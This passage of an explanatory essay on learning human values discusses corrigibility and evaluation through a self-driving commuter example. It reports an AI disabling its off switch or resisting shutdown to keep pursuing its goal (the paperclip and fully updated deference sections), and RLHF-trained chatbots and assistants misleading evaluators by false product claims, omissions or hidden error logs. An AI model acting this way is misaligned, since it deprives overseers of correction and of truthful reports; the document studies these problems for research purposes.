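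Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to notice when its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each one if that order had been its only evidence. Nearly any sensible order should pass, because some set of preferences usually makes it the best choice. If too many fail, the robot goes on obeying. This helped when features were missing and did little harm when none were. But a robot can pass the check and still be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It sees the person take what looks like the same action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then takes the bad action.

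Another problem is that the owners in the simulations made random mistakes, which average out over many orders, whereas habits don't. If a commuter asks for short gaps every morning out of habit but one day thinks about it and asks for a long one, a learner that pools the orders will probably treat the considered request as the mistake, so it would be most likely to disobey when the person was trying to change.

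Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Fully updated deference

In the gap example, with the values still at +2 and −3, the car has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident that the change is good.

| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which acting alone is better |
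|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 1.40 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

At 99%, even a very reliable person can hardly improve on the car's judgment. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a learner has gathered all the evidence it expects to get, it has no informational reason to let anyone overrule it.

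This may not matter much if the learner is right by then, but the learner may be confident because its model is wrong. For instance, a learner that mistakes a long-standing habit for many separate choices would assign no value to asking, even though asking might be the only way to discover the habit.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem with a deliberately silly example. An AI is built to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its designers try to shut it down, and argue that it should let them because only they know the color. But the AI can better achieve its goal by staying on, learning that the color is red, and then making red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned of a version of this. The off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, but they note that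 a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Astral Codex Ten also reports an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Otherwise it would stay uncertain and keep asking permission before doing anything that might be harmful. He added that an AI whose goal was only 0.1% off could still give people at least 99.9% of the value they would get from a perfect one, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

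Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking once it expects that further evidence won't resolve its remaining doubts, even if it isn't certain. If it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. He also thinks that every learning rule anyone knows how to write would end up far from what people value. According to the post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because behavior alone can't reveal which error model is right. Russell's reply may be good enough for a car, because the commuter can take the wheel or sell it. It is less reassuring for a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

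Keeping the learner uncertain on purpose makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified. It had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

The argument from authority is different, because a person's right to decide doesn't shrink as the learner becomes more confident. A friend who is certain which job you would enjoy still shouldn't accept it for you. On this view, deference is a constraint on how the learner acts, so it doesn't have to work out each time whether deferring is worthwhile.

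Carey reaches a similar design for a different reason, which is that programmers make mistakes. In one of his examples, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. An AI with this error prefers the risky action whatever anyone tells it, and a shutdown button doesn't help because the AI has no incentive to obey. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 outweighs anything people could gain. But if a separate piece of code always carries out the shutdown command, people can ask for the safe action and press the button if the AI takes the other one, which gives them an expected value of 0.9. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is wrong.

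He also shows that a faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. A value learner that had to obey every answer might similarly avoid asking, so it would also need a rule about when it must ask.

More recent proposals try to build deference into the AI's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI several separate goals in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, then keeping the off switch working, and the assigned task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can justify disobedience. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticizes the off-switch result for assuming that the AI already tries to do what is best for the person, because building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown.

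However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an AI can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off. If a commuter gives a vain or ignorant answer, the car will follow it. Supporters of deference can accept this risk for choices that mainly affect the commuter and are easy to reverse, but it is harder to accept for permanent ones.

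### Asking through dialogue

If the answer is going to stand, it matters how the learner asks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to help people work out what they think before it learns from them. It works as follows:

1. The system shows the user a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behavior, and the user says what is good or bad about each.
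2. The language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user explains why those features do or don't matter, and can go back and revise their earlier comments.
4. The system asks about the example whose rating it is least sure of.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behavior as that user would.

In the first study, 21 participants taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behavior in a simple game where agents pick apples in one another's orchards. In the second, nine participants taught it how an autonomous car should choose whom to harm in an unavoidable crash. Each participant then labeled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted labels it hadn't seen. They compared the system with a version that collected comments on examples without the reflective dialogue.

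| Method | "Respectful" behavior | Crash dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the participant's labels | 59% | 79% |

(The figures for "respectful" behavior give equal weight to both kinds of label, so that a system can't score well by always giving the more common one.)

Dialogue improved predictions in both studies, though the evidence from nine people is weak (p = .05). It seems most useful for a word like "respectful," which participants defined in very different ways. For the crash dilemmas, simple labels worked better. Participants spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue, while 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes at the pace they worked. But the network had an advantage because it received each dilemma as a ready-made list of features.

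The benefit of reflection is also hard to separate from the system's influence. Several participants in the first study said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what "respectful" meant, and seven of the 21 went back to revise their comments. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection helps. But participants labeled the scenarios after the dialogue, so if a suggestion changed someone's definition, it also changed the labels, which would make the dialogue look more accurate because the version without it had no record of the suggestion. Labels from before the dialogue, or from a month later, would help to show whether the system had learned values that participants already held or had given them new ones.

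Nobody in these studies demonstrated any behavior, so the studies didn't test whether people can settle a conflict between what they do and what they approve of.

### The costs of asking

In the first study, dialogues to define one word in one small game averaged 16 minutes, and the longest took 31. A person who had to do this for driving, groceries, news and music would soon start clicking whatever ended the conversation. In the gap example, asking a commuter who errs 20% of the time is worth 0.44 more than acting alone. If answering is as unpleasant as losing 0.5, the question isn't worth asking for a single trip, but it's easily worth asking if the answer covers a year of commuting. A learner should therefore ask mostly about conflicts that recur and matter, and let people decide which smaller conflicts it may settle itself.

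The wording of a question can also bias the answer. "Do you want to keep tailgating?" and "Do you want to keep your usual gap?" describe the same driving but would probably get different answers. Even a neutral question may present a false choice, since a commuter offered only short and long gaps can't say that it depends on the traffic. An open question avoids this but is harder to answer for people who struggle to put their preferences into words.

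People may also make up an answer on the spot. Blair and colleagues start from the view that people facing unfamiliar choices often construct their preferences instead of recalling ones they already have, and one of their participants reported deciding some of the crash dilemmas by "first instinct" or "vibes." Under the argument from authority, such an answer can still count as a decision, but it is much weaker evidence of what the person will want next month. The car could ask again after a few weeks, with different wording and after the commuter has tried both kinds of ride. If the answer changes, the car should rely on it less. If it stays the same, the commuter probably didn't invent it on the spot, although someone who wants to seem careful may give the same answer each time for that reason.

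## Whether endorsements reflect a flattering self-image

A commuter who keeps endorsing careful driving may like long gaps between cars. The self-image hypothesis offers another explanation, that people approve of behavior they believe, or would like to believe, is their own. The driving experiment gives this hypothesis some support, because students tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs and were often wrong about which style was theirs.

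The commuter would praise the careful ride whether the praise came from a considered value or a flattering self-image, so we can't distinguish the two from the praise alone, but changing the label on the ride might help. A commuter who values long gaps should rate a long-gap ride about equally highly whether the car labels it "your own driving" or a stranger's. If the rating comes from self-image, it should rise when the car labels the ride as the commuter's own and fall when the commuter learns that it was somebody else's.

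In an invented example, the commuter rates a long-gap ride and a short-gap ride. When the car labels the long-gap ride as the commuter's own, that ride scores two points higher. When the car moves the label to the short-gap ride, the two rides score the same. The long gap is therefore worth one point and the label another, since they add up in the first case and cancel in the second. A learner given only the first pair of ratings would estimate the commuter's preference for the long gap at twice its actual strength. Averaging the two differences removes the label's effect and gives the correct value of one point.

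Researchers would also have to say in advance what counts as flattering. Defensive driving is the obvious candidate, but in the plain lane change the students on average preferred a less defensive style than their own. Perhaps people like to seem confident on an easy maneuver. But if researchers call whatever people prefer flattering, no result could be evidence against the hypothesis. They could avoid this by asking people beforehand which driving style they would be proud of.

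### Seeing a bias in an algorithm but not in oneself

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) changed the label in this way, but asked about prejudice rather than driving. The research included nine experiments and more than 6,000 participants, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

In the first experiment, participants said how likely they were to rent various fictional Airbnb listings. Each listing gave a few details, including a star rating and the host's name, which was either distinctively African American or distinctively white. The researchers then described evidence that a host's race can bias such ratings. They showed each participant a set of ratings and asked, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Participants saw one of the following:

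- their own ratings, presented as their own;
- their own ratings, presented as an algorithm's;
- their own ratings, presented as another person's;
- the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their preferences.

Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. Other experiments found the same pattern for gender, age and attractiveness, and for ratings of ride-hailing drivers. Carey Morewedge, one of the researchers, adds in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the effect held for participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group. It also held when participants could earn a cash bonus by giving the same answer as another person who had seen the same decisions. The bonus discourages careless answers, but it rewards agreement, so it can't show whose answer was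 right.

Celiktutan and colleagues report that participants saw as much bias in the algorithms as in other people, so they were being lenient with themselves rather than especially harsh on machines. The label also made no difference to how much influence they saw from star ratings, which people generally don't mind admitting to. This selective leniency is roughly what we would expect from self-image bias.

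In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had been judging. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings were an algorithm's, which left those ratings less biased. This is close to the conflict a value learner faces, because a participant demonstrates a preference and then rejects the same behavior when it appears as a system's output.

On one reading, detachment removes a blind spot. Morewedge explains that people check their own decisions for bias by asking themselves whether they consciously thought about race or gender. They usually remember no such thought, so they conclude that they were fair. They can't inspect other people's thoughts, so they judge others by results. Someone who invites only men to speak on a panel may sincerely say that gender never crossed their mind, while the audience notices that every speaker is a man. If this is right,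 people judge behavior better when a system produces it than when they think of it as their own. A commuter who thinks "I was just keeping up with traffic" at the wheel may notice as a passenger that the gap is too short.

On a less hopeful reading, people's standards shift with the label. Morewedge also says that finding bias in an algorithm is less threatening than finding it in oneself, so people may be more willing to blame the algorithm. A company could then make people judge the same behavior more or less harshly by changing the label, and a learner that ignored the label would mistake its effect for a preference.

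Both could be true. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a review, attributes the blind spot partly to differences in how we perceive ourselves and others, and partly to a wish to protect self-esteem. The corrections made the ratings fairer, which seems to favor detachment, but the researchers had already told participants about the bias, so participants could have adjusted the ratings in the right direction without noticing the bias themselves. Most people also agree on which way to correct racial prejudice, which is unusual. If a commuter's opinion of a short gap depended on the label, we would have no similar standard for deciding which opinion to trust.

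A car could get the detached view without deceiving anyone, because the effect also appeared with real algorithms that had learned from participants' ratings. The car could show the commuter the driving style it had learned from them, say where the style came from, and probably still get a less defensive answer than if it replayed the commuter's own driving. It should also record what it told the commuter about each ride, so that it can later account for how that description affected the answer.

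### How well drivers know their own driving

A self-image distorts endorsements in a flattering direction only if it is too favorable. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, compared how 62 German drivers described their driving in a questionnaire with how they then drove on real roads. Each drove a Porsche Cayenne fitted with extra sensors around a 71.9-kilometer route, which took about an hour. The researchers told them to drive as they normally would and analyzed how they took 49 bends on rural roads.

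The questionnaire scored each driver on six styles: careful, angry, risky, anxious, dissociative (easily distracted) and distress-reducing. When the researchers classified drivers by their highest score, 87% came out as careful, which didn't match the impressions of the co-pilots who rode with them. The researchers therefore switched to scores that compared each driver with the others in the study.

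The 87% may partly reflect flattery, but it is weaker evidence of it than it seems. Few people would describe their driving as mainly angry, anxious or distracted, so "careful" could be the top style for almost anyone. A driver can also be careful most of the time and still follow other cars too closely. The co-pilots' impressions are a rather loose standard for deciding that so many drivers were wrong.

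Haselberger and colleagues then calculated 1,080 correlations between the six relative scores and 180 measures of driving. Only 31 were significant at the .01 level, all between .33 and .47 in size. If the tests were independent, about 11 would be significant by chance, though many of the measures overlap. Drivers who described themselves as riskier tended to have stronger and more variable acceleration along the road. A high "careful" score correlated only with measures of minimum sideways acceleration. The questionnaire scores predicted almost nothing about how drivers cut corners or where they positioned the car in the lane.

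These correlations don't measure how much people flatter themselves. If every driver claimed to leave a gap half a second longer than their real one, claims and gaps would correlate perfectly even though everyone was exaggerating. A car that measures gaps could correct for this by subtracting half a second from its owner's claim. This would be harder if some drivers exaggerated a lot and others not at all, because the car would have to learn how much each owner exaggerates.

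Haselberger and colleagues warn that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can affect driving questionnaires. Studies that compare people's answers with their driving suggest that the bias doesn't completely determine the answers. Haselberger and colleagues describe a study that followed 231 drivers in Israel over several months. Questionnaire scores for recklessness correlated with following distance, speed, and time spent over the limit and in the opposite lane. In a simulator study of 88 drivers in the Netherlands and Belgium, self-reported careful driving correlated modestly with following distance. Drivers might be less frank with a car that shares its data with their insurer.

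The wish to make a good impression can affect demonstrations as well, so a learner can't escape self-image bias just by ignoring what people say. Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have been more cautious because a co-pilot was watching, although the researchers had told them the drive wasn't an exam. A commuter who knows the car is learning from them may likewise drive unusually well for the first week.

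### Defending choices that people never made

People's approval can follow a label only if they believe the label or at least go along with it. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice, suggests that they often do. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first such experiment in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

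In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that explanations for swapped and genuine choices didn't differ significantly in qualities like certainty, specificity and emotion. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes findings of the same effect with consumer products, moral decisions and symptom reports. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, point to findings that immediately after people are told they chose an option they had rejected, they come to like it more.

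So a commuter's fluent explanation of why they like a ride doesn't show that they hold a considered value, because they might have come up with it after being given the label. But the photographs in the choice blindness experiment showed strangers, and choosing one face over another isn't obviously flattering. Choice blindness supports the claim that people accept what others attribute to them, but it isn't evidence either way about whether they prefer flattering attributions.

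Choice blindness experiments may not even show that people are blind to the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice them and say nothing. In their main experiment, 41 participants chose between pairs of photographs, and the researchers swapped the outcome in eight of the thirty trials. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they identified 84% of them, with fewer than one false pick each on average. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't report.

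Ten participants never reported a swap during the experiment. Eight of them said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen, and nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that something had gone wrong with the computer.

The test has some weaknesses. Participants might have worked out which pairs were swapped by asking which picture they would choose now, and a person's pupils can widen without the person clearly realizing what is wrong. But 30 of the 41 had described the changes before the researchers explained them, so many had clearly noticed. Participants were also trying to pick the picture that other people had rated as more beautiful. They may have defended the swapped pictures more readily because their own taste wasn't at stake.

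Grassi and colleagues' findings suggest that people know their own choices better than it seemed, but this doesn't solve the value learner's problem. If the car wrongly tells a commuter "here is your usual style" and the commuter politely explains why they like it, the learner records a false endorsement whether or not the commuter noticed the mistake. The remedy does depend on whether they noticed. A commuter who didn't notice needs to see the evidence, while one who is going along with the car may only need an invitation to disagree. The car could ask "Is this how you drive?" before asking for a rating.

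### When a self-image is also a commitment

Suppose the commuter does praise the careful ride because they like to think of themselves as careful. Defenders of endorsement can reply that the praise is still evidence of what the commuter values, because being careful is a flattering thought only to someone who thinks being careful is good. A self-image can also guide what people do. Someone who thinks of themselves as honest may hand in a lost wallet partly because they couldn't still see themselves that way if they kept it.

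Flattery and aspiration can therefore involve the same standard, but they differ in what people believe about themselves. Callard's music student knows she doesn't love string quartets yet, whereas the flattered commuter believes they already leave long gaps. If the commuter learned that they don't, they might start trying to, and an aspiration would replace the flattering belief.

People can admire a trait without wanting a machine to act on it. Someone may enjoy thinking of themselves as an adventurous eater and still want their usual pizza. A food-ordering assistant that treated this self-image as an instruction would often order meals they didn't want.

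The learner could find out more by telling people about the gap between what they do and what they praise, and then seeing what they are willing to give up. For the commuter, such a test might go as follows:

1. The commuter rates several rides without labels and guesses which one is most like their own driving.
2. The car shows them their real following distances next to those of the ride they rated highest.
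3. The commuter rates the rides again.
4. The car offers to adopt the style they now prefer, at a real cost, such as a monthly fee or three extra minutes on each trip.

A comparison group should rate the rides twice without seeing their own record in between, since ratings can drift on a second viewing.

To see how informative the answers might be, suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for commitment and mere self-image. In its model, a committed commuter has a 90% chance of still preferring long gaps after the disclosure and, if so, a 60% chance of paying for them. For a commuter with only a flattering self-image, those chances are 40% and 15%.

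| What the commuter does | Committed | Self-image only | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops preferring long gaps | 10% | 60% | 6 to 1 for self-image |
| Still prefers them but won't pay | 36% | 34% | About even |
| Still prefers them and pays | 54% | 6% | 9 to 1 for commitment |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the test needs both parts. A commuter who hears the truth and repeats their praise has given up nothing. If the commuter then refuses to pay, the learner knows little more than it did before the test, under these assumptions.

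Existing experiments have parts of this design. Basu and colleagues collected ratings and driving records but left out the disclosure, and Khambatta and colleagues asked about payment but didn't charge anyone. Celiktutan and colleagues let people correct behavior that came from them, but compared labels instead of telling them the truth and asking again.

Even when the commuter's choice has real consequences, the results could mislead. A commuter who learns that they tailgate may decide that short gaps are a sign of skill. Their approval of long gaps would then fall, but only because they had found a new way to think well of themselves. Asking again a few weeks later, when the embarrassment has worn off, might reveal this. People also make sacrifices to maintain a self-image, such as paying for a gym membership they don't use, so accepting a longer drive once doesn't prove much. It would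 be more convincing evidence that the commuter values long gaps if they kept accepting the extra three minutes on mornings when they were late and nobody else was in the car.

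## Whether people know the consequences of what they endorse

A commuter who has put up with three extra minutes on many late mornings knows fairly well what they give up for the careful ride. Someone who rates a short ride or a video clip has to guess at this. If they guess wrong, their rating can be a poor guide to what they want, even if it is sincere and free of vanity.

Suppose a car shows the commuter clips of two merges onto a busy road. In one, the car slows almost to a stop on the ramp, waits for a large gap and pulls in gently. In the other, it speeds up and takes a smaller gap. The first merge looks safer, so the commuter prefers it. But both clips end as the car joins the road, so the commuter never sees that the first merge made several drivers brake hard and left a queue on the ramp.

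Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many clips, but training makes this mistake worse because the learner searches for whatever scores well. The learner will keep slowing down as long as the clips look safer. If each further bit of slowing gains one point for looking safe but loses two for the trouble it causes traffic behind, each step leaves the commuter one point worse off.

Lang and Forré (2025) describe a case from 2017 in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Developers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved the attempt.

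### Rating advice before and after finding out

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce outputs that would score well. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually give this feedback right after a conversation, when they can only predict how the chatbot's advice will work out. The advice itself influences that prediction, so a chatbot can earn a better rating either by being more useful or by making the user too optimistic.

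Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees the result before giving feedback. A false claim can still affect what the user buys, but it can't make the purchase turn out better. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

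They tested the idea mainly on a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. One who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback.

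One chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the customers' score to 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes for that feedback, the score was still positive, at 0.12.

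Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

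| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the facts (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings slightly favored the chatbot that misled people, and a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no sign of a problem. The second ratings were very different, which is good evidence that ignorance can distort an endorsement and that information can correct it.

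However, the participants didn't spend their own money or receive a product, and the researchers had told them what to look for. The "consequence" they saw was a fact about the product, so giving them hindsight was much like checking a fact for them. It's harder to show someone what a year of cautious merging would be like.

Hindsight also helps only with the consequences that people see. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a suitable $950 model, although it had information about a suitable one for $770. The training had discouraged false claims but not omissions like this one, since the customer would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model had them too.

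The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the simulated period gets longer, assuming that later outcomes count for less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, an 11-step simulation leaves out 31% of the total weight, and a 51-step simulation leaves out less than 0.5%. A harm that appears only after years may therefore need a long simulation or a separate warning.

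Real evaluators can also miss things that are in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a language model's answers in a limited time, such as three to ten minutes. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and 18.3% for programming. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to their truth, and finds that RLHF significantly increased such statements.

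### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why this happens. They keep the Boltzmann choice model but assume that an evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a clip. The evaluator has a belief about what really happened, and judges the clip by the value they expect:

Apparent value of *o* = Σ B(*s* | *o*) × G(*s*)

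Here *s* is a full course of events, G(*s*) is its value to the evaluator, and B(*s* | *o*) is the probability the evaluator assigns to *s* after seeing *o*. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything, so it learns the apparent value and trains the system to maximize that.

For any behavior, the apparent and actual values are related as follows:

Apparent value = actual value + overestimate − underestimate

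Suppose training produces behavior that looks better than the best possible behavior but is actually worse. Apparent value minus actual value is then larger for the trained behavior than for the best behavior. So people must overestimate the trained behavior more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, and they call the second overjustification when the behavior is actually worse. They prove that at least one of these occurs whenever RLHF produces such behavior, assuming unlimited feedback and that the same events always produce the same observation.

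Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees a clean log may not suspect a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to hide errors without anyone intending deception. For overjustification, they consider an evaluator who is too suspicious of a short log, so the assistant learns to print a long one that the evaluator would rather not read. A car could similarly learn to brake early and often to show its passenger that it has noticed every hazard, which would make the ride slower and jerkier. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), the assistant can also take actions that reduce the information the person receives.

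A learner could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. But Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes fails even if the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believes. Suppose the commuter sees the cautious merge and thinks there is an 80% chance that traffic behind kept moving and a 20% chance that it had to brake. They value the clip at 0.6. That fits someone who gives moving traffic 1 and braking −1:

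0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

But it also fits someone who gives moving traffic 0.5 and braking 1:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

If every clip ends at the same point and leaves the commuter with the same belief, a learner can't use further ratings to tell the two apart. A learner that settled on the second would deliberately make other drivers brake. Extending each clip by thirty seconds would solve the problem.

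In four simulated tests of the software examples, a learner that modeled the evaluator's beliefs found the best behavior in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck.

Nobody has a belief about every detail of what a car did, so Lang and Forré model evaluators as thinking in terms of features, such as "grasped the ball." If the evaluator approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, the learner should treat this as approval of grasping, not of what the hand actually did. A mistaken rating can then be useful evidence, but only if the learner knows what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent such beliefs, and leave testing this to future work.

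Evaluators may also be wrong about what a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. For example, a commuter who assumes the car can react instantly might approve of a gap that would otherwise frighten them.

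Training can't guarantee that the car will answer honestly when people ask what happened behind it, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows. One system might report what it believes, while another predicts which answer people would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems get equally good feedback. They give different answers only later, on a question that people would get wrong. The paper proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behavior is certain to produce the honest system. This doesn't show that the dishonest one is likely, but a second camera facing backward would still be better evidence about the queue than the car's report.

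### People who act on false beliefs

People also drive on false beliefs, so the learner may still be misled if it goes back to watching the commuter drive. Suppose the commuter puts up with the stress of short gaps because they think it saves five minutes per trip, when it really saves thirty seconds. A learner that assumes the commuter knows the true figure will conclude that they value each minute ten times as much as they do. To save time, it may then take other risks that the commuter would never accept.

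Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs from behavior. Someone who skids on an icy road may have steered sensibly for the road they thought they were on. Ordinary IRL assumes that people know how their actions affect the world. Reddy and colleagues drop that assumption and split the problem in two:

1. Watch the person do tasks whose goals are already known, and find the beliefs about the world under which their actions would make the most sense.
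2. Use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The user didn't know this, and standard IRL learned the wrong reward function from their moves. It learned accurate rewards once it had the user's beliefs from the first step. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together did much worse, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that you can't tell from behavior alone what people want and how they err.

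The researchers also had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers built an assistant that used the slower physics to infer where a player expected the craft to go, then took whatever action would get it there in the real game. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of seven.

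People might play as if the game were slower because they react slowly, not because they have a false belief about its physics. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the real physics may also plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The players' goal was known throughout, so only the simulation tested whether the method helps a learner discover what people want. The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning.

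Demonstrators experience some of the consequences of their actions. A driver who brakes too late will feel the jolt and probably brake earlier next time, whereas someone who rates a clip gets no correction. But people mostly learn from experience about consequences that are immediate and common. If short gaps add a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash to each trip, about 64% of commuters who leave them on 9,000 trips over twenty years will never have that crash, and they may believe that their driving is safe. A driver who merges too cautiously may also never notice the queue behind, just like the person who watched the clip.

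### Judging after the fact

Hindsight gives people information, but it can also distort their judgment. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, which changes how likely people think an outcome was, from outcome bias, which changes how good they think the decision was. Researchers have found outcome bias in judgments of medical decisions, gambles, business decisions and soccer players.

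*Twin-2K-500* (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 people and repeated a well-known 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician decided to perform a bypass operation. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that the man died. They then rated the physician's decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The stated risk of dying from the operation also differed, at 8% in one version and 2% in the other. The risk was apparently higher in the version where the operation succeeded, which should have made that decision look worse.

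People in both groups still approved of the operation on average, so the outcome only changed how strongly they approved. In a closer case, it could change whether they approved. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the person had enough information to learn the real probabilities.

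Luck can mislead a learner even if people judge each outcome perfectly. Suppose that merging into a small gap usually saves time worth 1 to the commuter, but one time in a hundred it causes a terrifying near miss worth −200. Waiting for a larger gap is worth 0. The small gap has an expected value of:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

A commuter who sees how each merge turned out will prefer the small gap 99 times out of 100. A learner that only counts these preferences will choose the small gap, even though it is worse on average. The learner would do better to ask the commuter how good or bad each outcome was and weight the answers by how often each outcome occurs. This problem didn't arise in Liang and colleagues' shopping study because a television either had the right resolution or didn't.

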